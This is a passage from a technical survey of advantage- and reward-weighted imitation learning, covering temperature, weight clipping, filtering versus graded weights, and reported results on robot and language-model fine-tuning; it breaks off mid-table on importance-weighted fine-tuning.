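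Peng et al. and Wang et al. both cap their exponential weights at 20. A cap of 100 is common in recent work on goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains one controller to reach many goals. An advantage of 0.46 reaches a cap of 100 when β = 0.1, and an advantage of 0.15 reaches the cap of 20 when β = 0.05, the value Peng et al. report for AWR.

Whether 0.15 is a small advantage depends on its units. The algorithm printed in the AWR paper uses raw advantages, but two later papers say that Peng and colleagues standardized them. One is by Kozakowski and colleagues, and the other, *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2021), shares two authors with the AWR paper. The released AWR program therefore probably standardized advantages, although neither later paper reproduces its code. Both later papers also standardize advantages,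 and they use β = 1.

With standardized advantages, β = 0.05 would be an extreme setting. If the advantages are normally distributed, 44% of examples reach the cap of 20, and together they have 96% of the weight. The cap therefore determines almost all of the weighting, and halving β would have little effect. Without the cap, the target would have an average advantage 20 standard deviations above the mean, which no dataset could support. An older version of d3rlpy used β = 0.05 and a cap of 20 by default. At β = 1, only about one example in 700 reaches the cap, and the temperature determines nearly all the weights.

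If β = 0.05 applied to raw advantages, the result was probably similar. Total returns in several of the robot tasks run into the thousands, so many advantages would be much larger in magnitude than 0.15, and most weights would be either at the cap or close to zero. The published settings therefore don't show whether AWR's good results came from graded weights or from something close to a filter.

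Heavily clipped training can resemble a filter more closely with Adam than with stochastic gradient descent. A filter gives the selected examples a weight of 1, while heavily clipped training gives them 20. With stochastic gradient descent, that factor of 20 acts like a higher learning rate. Adam mostly cancels it, so filtering and clipped training take nearly the same steps. Kozakowski et al. and Mitchell et al. both used Adam.

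*LAPO*, an offline reinforcement learning method, replaces the exponential with two fixed weights, 0.9 for positive advantages and 0.1 for negative ones, because its experiments were sensitive to the temperature. If half the advantages are positive, the effective sample size (ESS) is 61% of the dataset, regardless of the reward's scale.

### Clipping the weight, the advantage or the gradient

Capping the advantage at c before exponentiation gives the same weights as capping the weight at exp(c/β). The two methods differ when β changes, because a fixed cap on the advantage then allows a different maximum weight. With the advantage capped at 1, the largest possible weight is 54.6 at β = 0.25 and 22,026 at β = 0.1.

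A limit of 20 can therefore have very different effects. Mitchell and colleagues describe clipping the exponent and list a limit of 20 in their settings. That would allow weights up to exp(20), or about 485 million. A standardized advantage in a batch of 256 can't exceed 16, so at β = 1 the exponent would never reach the limit.

To compute one of the factors in its token weights, TRACE clips a score to between −1 and 1, exponentiates it, and clips the result to between 0.5 and 1.5. The first clip never changes the final value, because the second already applies to any score above 0.41 or below −0.69. The factor's maximum is three times its minimum, so the bound given earlier for min-max scaling guarantees an ESS of at least 75% if this factor is the only weight. TRACE then clips the combined weights to the 5th and 95th percentiles of the batch. Percentile limits adjust to the scale of the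 weights, but they change the most extreme weights even when all the weights are similar.

When a method multiplies several weights together, it also matters whether the cap is applied before or after multiplying. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), which trains language models on rewards from another AI system, multiplies an advantage weight by a regularization weight and caps the product, partly to stop gradients from vanishing. Suppose these weights are 50 and 0.3 and the cap is 20. Capping the advantage weight first gives a product of 6, while capping the product leaves it at 15.

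Unlike weight clipping, gradient norm clipping scales down the whole batch's gradient when the gradient's norm exceeds a limit. The step gets shorter but keeps its direction, and every example's contribution shrinks by the same factor, so one example can still dominate its batch. In the batch of eight at β = 0.25, the best response would still have 96% of the weight and the ESS would still be 1.1. Gradient norm clipping does prevent a single batch from causing an enormous update, and it makes batches with large total weights count more like the others, much as dividing the weights by their sum does.

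### Caps that grow with the sample

Statisticians face the same tradeoff in importance sampling. In *Truncated Importance Sampling* (2008), Ionides caps each weight at √n times the average weight, where n is the number of samples. If the weights average 1, the mean squared capped weight is at most √n, so the variance of a weighted average of n samples is at most about 1/√n, which approaches zero as n grows. The bias also approaches zero, because the cap rises with n and affects a shrinking share of the total weight. Both results hold even if the uncapped weights have infinite variance.

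For the eight responses at β = 0.25, Ionides' rule gives a cap of 1,093. Only the best response exceeds it, and clipping that response's weight raises the ESS from 1.1 to just 1.2. With normally distributed, standardized advantages and β = 1, the average weight is 1.65, so the rule gives a cap of 26 for a batch of 256 and 165 for a dataset of 10,000. The usual cap of 20 is close to the batch cap but much lower than the dataset cap. Whether to apply the rule to the batch or the dataset depends on whether the aim is to limit noise in individual steps or in the final model, since many steps average out some of the noise.

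Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, developed by Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, keeps the largest weights distinct. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights (at most a fifth of the sample), then replaces them with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, in the same order. The best example still has the largest weight, but the exact size of that weight no longer depends on one extreme draw.

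The shape parameter k of the fitted curve is also a diagnostic. Larger values mean a heavier tail, and the variance of the weights is finite only when k is below 0.5. In practice, the weighted average may be unreliable when the estimate of k is above about 0.7. Because k describes how quickly the weights grow towards the extreme, it can show a problem that ESS doesn't show. But if all the observed weights are equal, as in the example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, k can't show that an excellent response is missing from the data.

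A fifth of eight responses is one or two, too few to fit a curve. If the dataset is fixed, the reward weights can be smoothed over all of it before training, but this treats responses to different prompts as one sample. Without suitable baselines, the largest weights may go to responses to easy prompts instead of to good responses.

### Softer limits

Raising exponential weights to a power below 1 is the same as raising the temperature, and it keeps the weights in the same order. A power of 0.27 turns β = 0.25 into β = 0.92, the temperature compared with clipping earlier.

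*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) sets the temperature automatically. It spreads the weight of each response over its tokens, with an average weight of 1, and starts from a temperature of 1. If any weight falls outside the range from 0.25 to 4, it searches for a temperature that brings them all inside. For the eight responses, the same limits would give a temperature of about 1.74, because the worst response's weight is below 0.25 at lower temperatures. Changing the temperature preserves the order of the weights, while a cap changes only the weights above it. But one outlier can change the temperature for every other example, a problem shared by the min-max scaling of Tang and colleagues.

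Another option is to replace the exponential with a straight line:

$$\exp(A/\beta) \;\approx\; 1 + A/\beta.$$

The linear approximation is good only when the advantage is small compared with β. At A = β/2 it gives a weight of 1.5 instead of 1.65, and at A = 2β it gives 3 instead of 7.4. A response with A below −β gets a negative linear weight, so training would lower its probability. In the batch of eight, this happens to the worst response at β = 1 but not at β = 2.

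*ARM* (2026) avoids negative weights by clipping at both ends. It trains robots on recorded demonstrations and estimates how much progress each step makes. The weight rises linearly from 0, at two standard deviations below the batch mean, to 1, at two standard deviations above it. Between those limits it is proportional to 1 + z/2, where z is the standardized progress, which is the linear approximation with a temperature of two standard deviations. If progress is normally distributed, the ESS is about 81% of the batch, and average progress rises by about half a standard deviation. *ARM* describes the clipping as a way to filter out steps that go backwards, but under the same assumption only about 2% of steps get a weight of zero.

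Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, use the linear form to improve motion in generated videos. Ordinary fine-tuning on real videos weakened their model's motion, so they added advantage-weighted training on the model's own videos. They replace exponential weights with 1 + A/β for stability, then drop the 1, arguing that the fine-tuning on real videos already supplies an unweighted imitation term.

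That reason is incomplete, because the 1 would make the model imitate its own videos instead of real ones. Dropping the 1 should still do little harm, because the average gradient of the log-likelihood is zero when samples come from the current model, as in the earlier argument about baselines. But Ye and colleagues reuse each set of generated videos for ten passes, so the average is only approximately zero.

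On a fixed dataset, dropping the 1 would be much riskier, because the weights would add up to zero and training could lower the probability of below-average responses without limit. In *SHIFT*, the real videos help prevent this, and clipping the advantages limits the size of the weights. Without the 1, the temperature no longer affects the relative weights of the generated videos, only how much they count compared with the real ones. Ye and colleagues didn't test exponential weights against linear ones, so their results don't show how much the approximation hurts performance.

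## When does a simple filter do as well as graded weights?

Filtered imitation has no temperature to tune, but it ignores differences in reward among the examples that pass the filter. Pass-or-fail rewards have no such differences, so a filter loses nothing in that case. With graded rewards, whether a filter does as well as graded weights depends on how much data there is and how reliable the scores are.

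### From imitation to the greedy limit

As β falls, exponential weights move training from plain imitation to the greedy limit, where the result depends on how many examples share the top score.

With pass-or-fail rewards (1 or 0), all passing responses get the same weight, and each failure gets exp(−1/β) times that weight. Training at temperature β therefore has the same objective, on average, as keeping every pass and a random fraction exp(−1/β) of the failures. That fraction is 37% at β = 1, 14% at β = 0.5 and 0.7% at β = 0.2. If 25% of the responses pass, a model that fits these weights exactly passes 48%, 71% and 98% of the time at those temperatures, respectively. Lowering β only reduces the fraction of failures kept, and as β approaches 0, training becomes filtered imitation, which keeps only the passes.

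Subtracting each prompt's mean reward breaks this equivalence by giving passes on harder prompts more weight. At β = 0.1, a pass on a prompt with a 10% pass rate has 2,981 times the weight of a pass on one with a 90% pass rate. Lowering β further eventually puts all the weight on the hardest prompts with at least one pass.

When rewards are graded, lowering the temperature concentrates the weight on fewer examples than the filter keeps, and eventually on a single one. In the batch of eight, exponential weights at β = 0.64 have the same divergence as the filter that keeps above-average rewards. Their average reward is higher (3.57 instead of 3.33), but their ESS is lower (2.1 instead of 3).

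*Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) presents the binary filter as the limit of exponential weights as β approaches zero. Its proof shows that the weights of examples with negative advantages vanish, but does not cover the relative weights of the other examples. As β shrinks, those weights grow more unequal unless the positive advantages are all the same or the weights have a cap. *DigiRL* (2024), which trains agents to control devices, uses a filter to avoid tuning β.

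### Keeping the best of n

Another simple filter draws n responses to a prompt and keeps only the best. If q is a response's quantile among all possible responses, the best of n has the density n qⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 must all score lower. Its divergence from the original distribution is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n q^{n-1}\ln\!\big(n q^{n-1}\big)\,dq = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The next table compares this filter with exponential weights at the same divergence, for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ.

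| n | KL (nats) | Best of n: gain in reward | Share of samples kept | Exponential: β | Gain in reward | ESS, as a share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 25% | 0.89σ | 1.13σ | 28% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 6.3% | 0.52σ | 1.92σ | 2.5% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34σ | 1.6% | 0.40σ | 2.52σ | 0.17% |

Exponential weights give higher reward than the filter in every row, as they must at equal divergence, but only by 8% to 10%. At n = 4 they do this without reducing the effective sample size below the filter's. At n = 16, however, they leave 255 effective examples out of 10,000, compared with 625 for the filter, and at n = 64 they leave about a ninth as many as the filter.

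The order reverses if the effective number of examples is fixed instead of the divergence. When that number is 6.3% of the samples, exponential weights gain 1.67σ at a divergence of 1.39 nats, the best of 16 gains 1.77σ at 1.84 nats, and a filter that keeps the top 6.3% of one large pool gains 1.97σ at 2.77 nats. Graded weights are better when distance from the data is the main constraint, and filters are better when data is scarce.

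The figures for exponential weights also assume a large pool of responses to each prompt. With 16 responses, no weighting can have a higher average reward than the best response, so exponential weights gain less than 1.77σ.

### Critic Regularized Regression

In 2020, Wang and colleagues compared filters with exponential weights on simulated robots, using three versions of their method, Critic Regularized Regression. The first used exponential weights with β = 1 and a cap of 20. The second, "binary", kept a recorded action if its estimated value was above the average value of four actions sampled from the current policy. The third, "binary max", kept it if its estimated value was above the highest of the four. The table shows average returns on some of the tasks.

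| Task | Plain imitation | Exponential | Binary | Binary max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 386 | 664 | 860 | 858 |
| Walker, standing | 386 | 797 | 881 | 929 |
| Cheetah, running | 407 | 577 | 453 | 415 |
| Rodent, timing two taps | 325 | 543 | 615 | 588 |
| Rodent, jumping gaps | 463 | 957 | 492 | 392 |
| Humanoid, running | 382 | 586 | 412 | 226 |
| Humanoid, running down a corridor | 220 | 918 | 484 | 245 |

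The binary filter beat exponential weights on nine of the 16 control and locomotion tasks. But exponential weights won by larger margins, and averaged 628 across all 16, compared with 552 for the filter. The two performed similarly on four further tasks with a robot arm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the filters did well on simple tasks because a few good actions are enough to learn them, while exponential weights let too many poor actions through. On humanoid running, the binary filter kept only 10–12% of the actions and binary max only 2–5%, which may be too few to learn from. The scores fit this explanation, since binary max did worse than plain imitation. Cheetah running fits it less well, because exponential weights did best there even though it was one of the easier tasks.

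The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because all three versions used exponential weights when acting. They sampled several actions from the trained policy and chose among them with probabilities that rose with estimated value. Wang and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each run, as measured in the simulator, which hides any decline late in training.

Wang and colleagues found one reason to expect such a decline. The share of recorded actions that binary max kept rose during training, when it should have fallen, because fewer recorded actions should be better than the policy's own as the policy improves. They attribute the rise to overestimated values for the recorded actions, which would let more poor ones through the filter.

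### Nine settings on three tasks

In *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, Grigsby and Qi tested how well a choice of exponential weights carries over from one task to another. They tried three ways of scaling the advantage, each with three temperatures, on datasets that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour.

| Scaling of the advantage | β | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
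|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 2 | 4,138 | 3,577 | 7,942 |
| Clipped | 1 | 4,203 | 3,575 | 6,109 |
| Clipped | 1/3 | 4,446 | 3,326 | 10,280 |
| PopArt | 1/3 | 1,046 | 3,622 | 5,158 |
| PopArt | 0.2 | 1,817 | 3,496 | 3,575 |
| PopArt | 0.1 | 4,509 | 26 | 3,852 |
| Normalized | 1 | 1,281 | 458 | 4,252 |
| Normalized | 0.1 | 899 | 250 | 4,135 |
| Normalized | 0.01 | 639 | 393 | 4,091 |

PopArt with β = 0.1 was the best setting on Walker2d and the worst on Hopper, where it scored 26, compared with 3,622 for β = 1/3. Grigsby and Qi found very little correlation between a setting's ranks on different tasks and concluded that a good default would be hard to pick in advance.

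That conclusion seems too strong for the clipped advantages, which finished in the top five on every task at all three temperatures. Most of the instability came from PopArt, and normalization did poorly almost everywhere. The scaling method therefore mattered at least as much as the temperature. The table gives a single score per setting and doesn't show how much repeated runs varied.

Grigsby and Qi used a binary filter in all their later experiments because exponential weights were hard to tune. They had not included a binary filter in this comparison, so their choice was not based on evidence that a filter scores higher.

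Their main experiments mixed good behaviour with much larger amounts of bad. The noisiest dataset that still contained expert data had 100,000 expert steps and about 65 times as many poor ones. In a typical task, more than half of the data had a negative advantage, and in some cases 90% did. At 90%, a filter uses only about 51 examples from a batch of 512. Many advantages were also so close to zero that random errors in the estimates decided whether an example passed the filter.

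Grigsby and Qi used prioritized sampling to fill the batches with useful examples, drawing an example more often when its most recent positive advantage was larger. They still trained the value network on uniform samples, so that they could find good examples that its earlier estimates had missed. The next table shows average returns on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Task and dataset | Plain imitation | Binary filter | Filter with prioritized sampling |
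|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, noisiest data | 69 | 502 | 828 |
| Quadruped, noisiest data | 99 | 540 | 728 |
| Reacher, noisiest data | 17 | 947 | 961 |
| Reacher, best data | 134 | 451 | 137 |
| Cheetah, best data | 349 | 100 | 84 |

Prioritized sampling helped most when good examples were rare, but on the best data it could erase all of the filter's gains. Plain imitation beat both methods on the cheetah task, where most of the examples a filter removes were probably worth copying.

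Because prioritized sampling draws large advantages more often, it turns a filter into a form of graded weighting. Grigsby and Qi also tried giving all positive advantages the same priority, which is the closest they came to testing graded weights against a filter. In ten of 14 comparisons, the returns differed by about 60 points or less. Graded priorities did better by 237 and 258 points on two of the walker datasets, while equal priorities did better on two of the reacher datasets, but with very wide error margins. Grigsby and Qi suspect the two schemes performed so similarly because most advantages were small and close together.

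*Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding competition for robots, also applied exponential weights through the sampler. It limits advantages to between −2 and 2, so at β = 1 it draws the best video frames 55 times as often as the worst, and frames with low weights rarely take up space in a batch. If the scores are fixed in advance, a filter gets this benefit more simply, by deleting the rejected examples before training.

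### Later comparisons

*WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a filter from that of graded weights on a real two-armed robot that folds T-shirts. A model estimates how fast each moment of a human demonstration advances the task, where 1 is the normal pace. The graded weights equal this estimated speed, so they are linear, not exponential.

| Training data and weights | Share of data kept | Successes out of 20 | Shirts folded per hour |
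|---|---|---|---|
| All data, equal weights | 100% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Speed above 0, graded weights | 97.0% | 3 | 2.3 |
| Speed above 1, equal weights | 34.4% | 16 | 18.0 |
| Speed above 1, graded weights | 34.4% | 19 | 27.4 |

The filter accounted for most of the improvement, and graded weights without a strict filter barely helped. If the two versions with the strict filter were equally good, a gap as large as 16 versus 19 successes would appear about a third of the time. Yu and colleagues treat such differences as descriptive. The gain in speed is more suggestive. However, steeper weights might have made the strict filter less important.

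*SPAR* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used weights to train small corrections to a controller that had learned by imitation, and varied the filter and the temperature separately on four simulated tasks. In the table, "filter" means that examples with positive advantages get equal weight and the rest get none, while the exponential weights include every example.

| Task | Equal weights | Filter | Exponential, β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 |
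|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 99.0 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 94.9 | 101.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 87.8 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| Manipulating a pen | 56.4 | 64.8 | 56.9 | 76.2 | 56.3 |
| Large maze | 45.0 | 32.5 | 48.3 | 71.0 | 65.0 |

The filter did better than exponential weights at every temperature on HalfCheetah and worse at every temperature in the maze. On the pen task, exponential weights did much better than the filter at β = 0.3 but worse at the other two temperatures, so their advantage depended on choosing β well.

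Zhao and colleagues attribute the maze result to low-advantage steps that connect parts of different recorded routes. The robot must combine these parts to reach the goal, where it gets its only reward. A filter can remove a connecting step if its estimated advantage falls just below zero, whereas exponential weights keep the step at a reduced weight. On HalfCheetah, the best result (97.0) came from combining a filter with exponential weights at β = 0.3. Part of the training applied the weights to actions that the model had generated, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reweighting recorded data.

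Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also prefer weighting to filtering, because a filter would discard most of a dataset in which high returns are rare. Their main experiments did not compare the two.

A third option is to train on everything and tell the model which examples are good, so that it can later be asked for good behaviour. In *STEAM* (2026), exponential weights raised a robot's success rate at folding towels from 33.3% to 73.3%, but training with a binary label for good and bad steps did better still. *STEAM* attributes the gap to advantages that always lie between −1 and 1, which leave too much weight on failed steps. A low enough temperature should fix that, since the largest possible ratio between weights is 7.4 at β = 1 but 22,026 at β = 0.2. In contrast, Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement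 Learning via Advantage Guidance*, found that the same labelling method usually did worse than their own, which uses the size of the advantage. They attribute this to the information lost in a binary label.

### Why reward errors count against the greedy limit

Suppose the measured reward is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Any weighting based on the measured reward then raises true quality by half as much as it raises the measured reward. Keeping the best of 16 raises true quality by 0.88σ, and exponential weights at the same divergence raise it by 0.96σ. The advantage of graded weights is half what it was without noise, but they still leave only 40% as many effective examples as keeping the best of 16.

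Noise of this kind reduces the benefit of a low temperature, but true quality still rises as β falls. If errors are concentrated among the highest scores, lowering β can reduce true quality. In the batch of eight, suppose the scorer mistakenly gives the worst response a 5 instead of a 0. A filter for above-average scores keeps that response and three good ones, and their average true reward is 2.50. Exponential weights at β = 1 put 56% of the weight on the misscored response, which lowers the average to 1.42, below the 2.00 of plain imitation. The best temperature, about 7, gives an average of only 2.02.

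Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse a judge with a consistent bias. In their model, a predictor generates several numerical answers to a question. The judge scores each one by its squared distance from the judge's reference answer, with smaller distances scoring higher. The procedure then picks one answer with probability proportional to exp(score/β), where β is the temperature. If the reference answer is wrong enough, the expected error is lowest at an intermediate temperature.

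The calculation is short if there are many candidates and the predictor is right on average. Measure distances in standard deviations of the predictor's answers, and let e be the distance between the judge's preferred answer and the truth. The exponential weights then move the average answer towards the judge's and reduce the spread. The expected squared error is

$$1 - u + e^2u^2, \qquad u = \frac{2}{2+\beta},$$

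where u runs from 0 for a random choice to 1 for the greedy limit. The term −u is the benefit of a narrower spread, and e²u² is the harm from the judge's bias. The error is lowest at u = 1/(2e²), or in the greedy limit if e is below about 0.71.

| Judge's error, e | Squared error, random choice | Greedy limit | Best temperature | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2 |
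| 2 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.94 | 14 |

The greedy limit is justified when the judge is good. With a poor judge, greedy selection is four times worse than a random choice, and the judge helps very little even at the best temperature.

Halder and Pehlevan saw the same pattern when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school mathematics questions and a second language model, the judge, scored the answers. The error was lowest at an intermediate temperature, and giving the judge a more detailed prompt lowered the best temperature. With a much stronger judge that checked each step of the reasoning, greedy selection improved almost steadily as the number of candidates grew.

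This analysis concerns selection among a finished model's answers at inference, with no training. The bias should still carry over to training, because with many candidates the selected answer follows the same exponentially weighted distribution that is the target of weighted likelihood training. In training, the model also has to learn that distribution from a limited number of effective examples, so the best temperature is probably higher for training than for selection.

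## What have experiments on language models shown?

The main language-model experiments with exponential weights used either very high or very low temperatures. The high temperatures made the weights nearly equal. The low ones, combined with the cap, made the weights act as a filter, with most examples getting either the maximum weight or almost none. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about graded weights between the two extremes, though they provide some about clipping.

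### Pretraining on scored text

Korbak and colleagues' 2023 pretraining experiments covered three kinds of unwanted text: toxic sentences, personal information, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. For toxicity, a sentence's reward was minus its probability of being toxic, according to a classifier. For personal information, it was minus the number of items of personal information per character. For code, each line's reward was minus the number of style violations per character.

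Besides RWR, AWR and filtering, the comparison included conditional training, a form of the labelling approach described earlier. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, and the model later generates text starting from the "good" marker. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score to 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for standard training. Filtering ranked first or second on all three tasks, but on two of them it also reduced general ability the most, measured by how far the model's output diverged from that of a much larger model. RWR and AWR reduced unwanted text only slightly and still reduced general ability significantly.

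The published temperatures may explain why the weighting had so little effect. The table shows the weight of a typical piece of unwanted text relative to clean text with the same baseline.

| Task | Unwanted text | Reward | RWR: β | Relative weight | AWR: β | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | A certainly toxic sentence | −1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Personal information | Two items in 100 characters | −0.02 | 10 | 0.998 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
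| Code style | One violation in 40 characters | −0.025 | 10 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.98 |

If the program used rewards in the units the paper describes, RWR on personal information and code style was almost the same as plain training. Giving the sentence with personal information a tenth of the weight of a clean one would require a β of about 0.009, more than 1,000 times lower than the one used. The units don't matter for filtering and conditional training, because they only compare each reward with a threshold.

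The toxicity result is harder to explain. If 1.41% of sentences were certainly toxic and the rest were clean, a model that fit the weights exactly at β = 1 would produce only 0.52% toxic sentences, and β = 0.39 would be enough to match conditional training. Real toxicity scores are less clear-cut, though, and a sentence with a score of 0.2 keeps 82% of its weight at β = 1.

Weights this similar discard little data, so something else probably caused the loss of general ability. On the toxicity task, RWR and AWR used batches of 1,024, compared with 64 for plain training, so they made a sixteenth as many updates on the same number of tokens.

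Korbak and colleagues chose β by comparing unwanted text and general ability across the settings they tried, but they don't list the values they rejected. Their appendix includes an ablation of the threshold for filtering and conditional training, but not of β. This makes the experiment weak evidence against reward weighting, though it is still good evidence for conditional training.

### Fine-tuning on a fixed set of scored responses

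Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, compared similar methods on an 8-billion-parameter chat model. They started from a supervised fine-tuned model and trained it on about 100,000 responses scored by a reward model. They standardized the rewards, used β = 5 for RWR, and filtered for responses with above-average rewards. For conditional training, they put the numerical reward in the prompt.

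They also trained a model with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model generates new responses during training. GPT-4 then rated each model's answers to 160 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Method | Average GPT-4 score | Training cost (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | – |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| RWR, β = 5 | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional training | 7.06 | 65 |
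| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Human raters also ranked RWR last and found conditional training about as good as PPO. Filtering placed above the starting model both in their rankings and in rankings computed from GPT-4's scores for each prompt.

At β = 5, a response two standard deviations above the mean has 2.2 times the weight of one two standard deviations below it. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the effective sample size is 96% of the dataset, and the weights raise the average reward of the target distribution by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 for the filter. RWR was therefore close to another round of unweighted fine-tuning.

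Such mild weighting can't explain why the model got worse than its starting point. The data is a more likely cause. Some of the 100,000 responses came from the comparisons used to train the reward model, which include responses that people rejected. The RWR model also gave some very short answers, such as a two-word reply when asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more. Training on the same responses with equal weights would show how much of the decline came from the data, but Hu and colleagues don't report such a run or results for any other value of β.

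Conditional training can also target much higher rewards than weighting can. Hu and colleagues asked their model for responses with a reward of 5, although most of the training rewards were between −2.5 and 2.5. Exponential weights would need a β of 0.2 to target an average of 5, which would leave about one effective example in 70 billion. Putting a high reward in the prompt doesn't guarantee a response that good, but it lets the model learn from the whole dataset.

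### Exponential weights on new responses

*Direct Advantage Regression* (DAR) applies exponential weights to responses that the model generates during training. In its main experiments, Qwen2-7B writes four responses to each prompt and a 72-billion-parameter model scores them. The program subtracts the mean score of the four, standardizes the resulting advantages over the batch, and computes

$$w = \min\!\left\{\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\rho}\exp\!\left(\frac{A}{\beta}\right),\; 20\right\}.$$

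Here π_ref is the starting model and π_t is the model that generated the response. The first factor lowers the weight of responses that have become more probable since training began. The main experiments use β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1.

As with AWR, these settings make the weights nearly a filter for above-average responses. If the advantages are normally distributed and the first factor is ignored, the effective sample size is 47% of the batch.

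The low temperature also makes the first factor almost irrelevant for good responses. A response whose reward is one standard deviation above the mean has an exponential weight of exp(20). At ρ = 0.1, the product falls below 20 only if the response is at least 170 nats more probable under the current model than under the starting one. At ρ = 0.8, about 21 nats is enough. This fits an ablation in which raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.8 led to shorter responses and lower win rates.

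The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred each trained model's response over the starting model's. DPO trains on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method in which the baseline for each response is the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. In "Best of 4", the model is trained to imitate only the highest-scoring response in each group.

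| Method | Summarization | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed human comparisons | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| DPO, new responses compared by AI | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| PPO | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| RLOO | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Best of 4 | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

DAR had the highest win rate on all three tasks, but best of 4 nearly matched it on summarization and was 1.5 points behind on harmlessness. The summaries from best of 4 were much longer, averaging 409 characters compared with 250 for DAR.

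Best of 4 filters more strictly than DAR. For normally distributed rewards, its gain is 1.03 standard deviations per round, as calculated earlier. The DAR weights gain about 0.75 and have nearly twice the effective sample size. This could explain why DAR did better on helpfulness, but the training schedules also differed. DAR made four updates for each batch of new responses, while best of 4 made one.

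A second experiment started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and used a stronger reward model, trained on human preferences. The test was MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. The starting model scored 8.40, best of 4 scored 8.42, RLOO scored 8.50 and DAR scored 8.53. The gap between DAR and RLOO was smaller than the reported error margins.

The paper also varied the temperature, the cap and the number of responses on the helpfulness task. Results were best at β = 0.05, nearly equal at 0.01 and 0.03, and worse at 0.1. This is a weak test of temperature because the cap keeps the weights nearly the same over that range. If advantages are normally distributed, weighting raises their average by 0.81 standard deviations at β = 0.01, 0.86 at 0.05 and 0.92 at 0.1. Raising β usually makes the weights less selective, but here it makes them slightly more selective because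 fewer responses reach the cap. The decline at 0.1 may have come from random variation or from the first factor, which affects more responses at higher temperatures.

A weight cap of 20 worked better than the higher and lower caps tested. The cap also determines how much above-average responses outweigh those in groups where all four scores are tied, since tied responses have an exponential weight of 1. The number of responses per prompt mattered little, and even one gave nearly the best result. A single response can't be compared with others to the same prompt, so a separate baseline for each prompt seems to have been unimportant on this task.

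### Weights based on changes in probability

Weights can also depend on how training has changed the probability of a response. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, call their version importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning, or iw-SFT. It starts from a dataset of good responses and multiplies each log-likelihood by

$$w = \frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

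where q is a recent copy of the model being trained and π_ref stands for the source of the data. The ratio is meant to counter the loosening of the lower bound on the expected reward, described earlier. The bound tightens as q approaches the current model, but the weights then become more unequal. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu and colleagues respond to the same problem by anchoring q to the base model, while Qin and Springenberg clip the weights.

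They illustrate the method with two slot machines. The left one pays 1 half the time, the right one always pays 1, and the data contains equal numbers of plays on each. Filtering for wins leaves twice as many plays on the right machine, so a model that imitates the remaining plays chooses it two thirds of the time and wins 0.83 on average. Importance weights then give plays on the right machine more weight because the model now prefers it. A second exact fit raises the ratio of right to left plays to 4 to 1, a third raises it to 8 to 1, and the model eventually always chooses the right machine.

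After k rounds, importance weighting gives the same ratio as exponential weights with β = 1/k and the logarithm of each machine's win rate as the reward. It therefore acts like a temperature that falls during training. For language models, Qin and Springenberg limited the weights to between 0.2 and 1.8. In this example, those limits would stop the ratio at 18 to 1, so the model would choose the right machine 95% of the time and win 0.97 on average.

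This argument depends on repeated choices in the same situation, but the language-model experiment used 1,000 questions with one worked solution each, all treated as equally good. A model flexible enough to memorize such data would reach the same result with any positive weights, though the weights could still affect what it learned first and how well it generalized.

The solutions came from a stronger model whose probabilities were unavailable, so Qin and Springenberg used their starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as π_ref. The next table compares their results with published results for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model on the same data. "Extra thinking" means adding the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop reasoning. AIME is a mathematics competition.

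| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With extra thinking | iw-SFT | iw-SFT, weights per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
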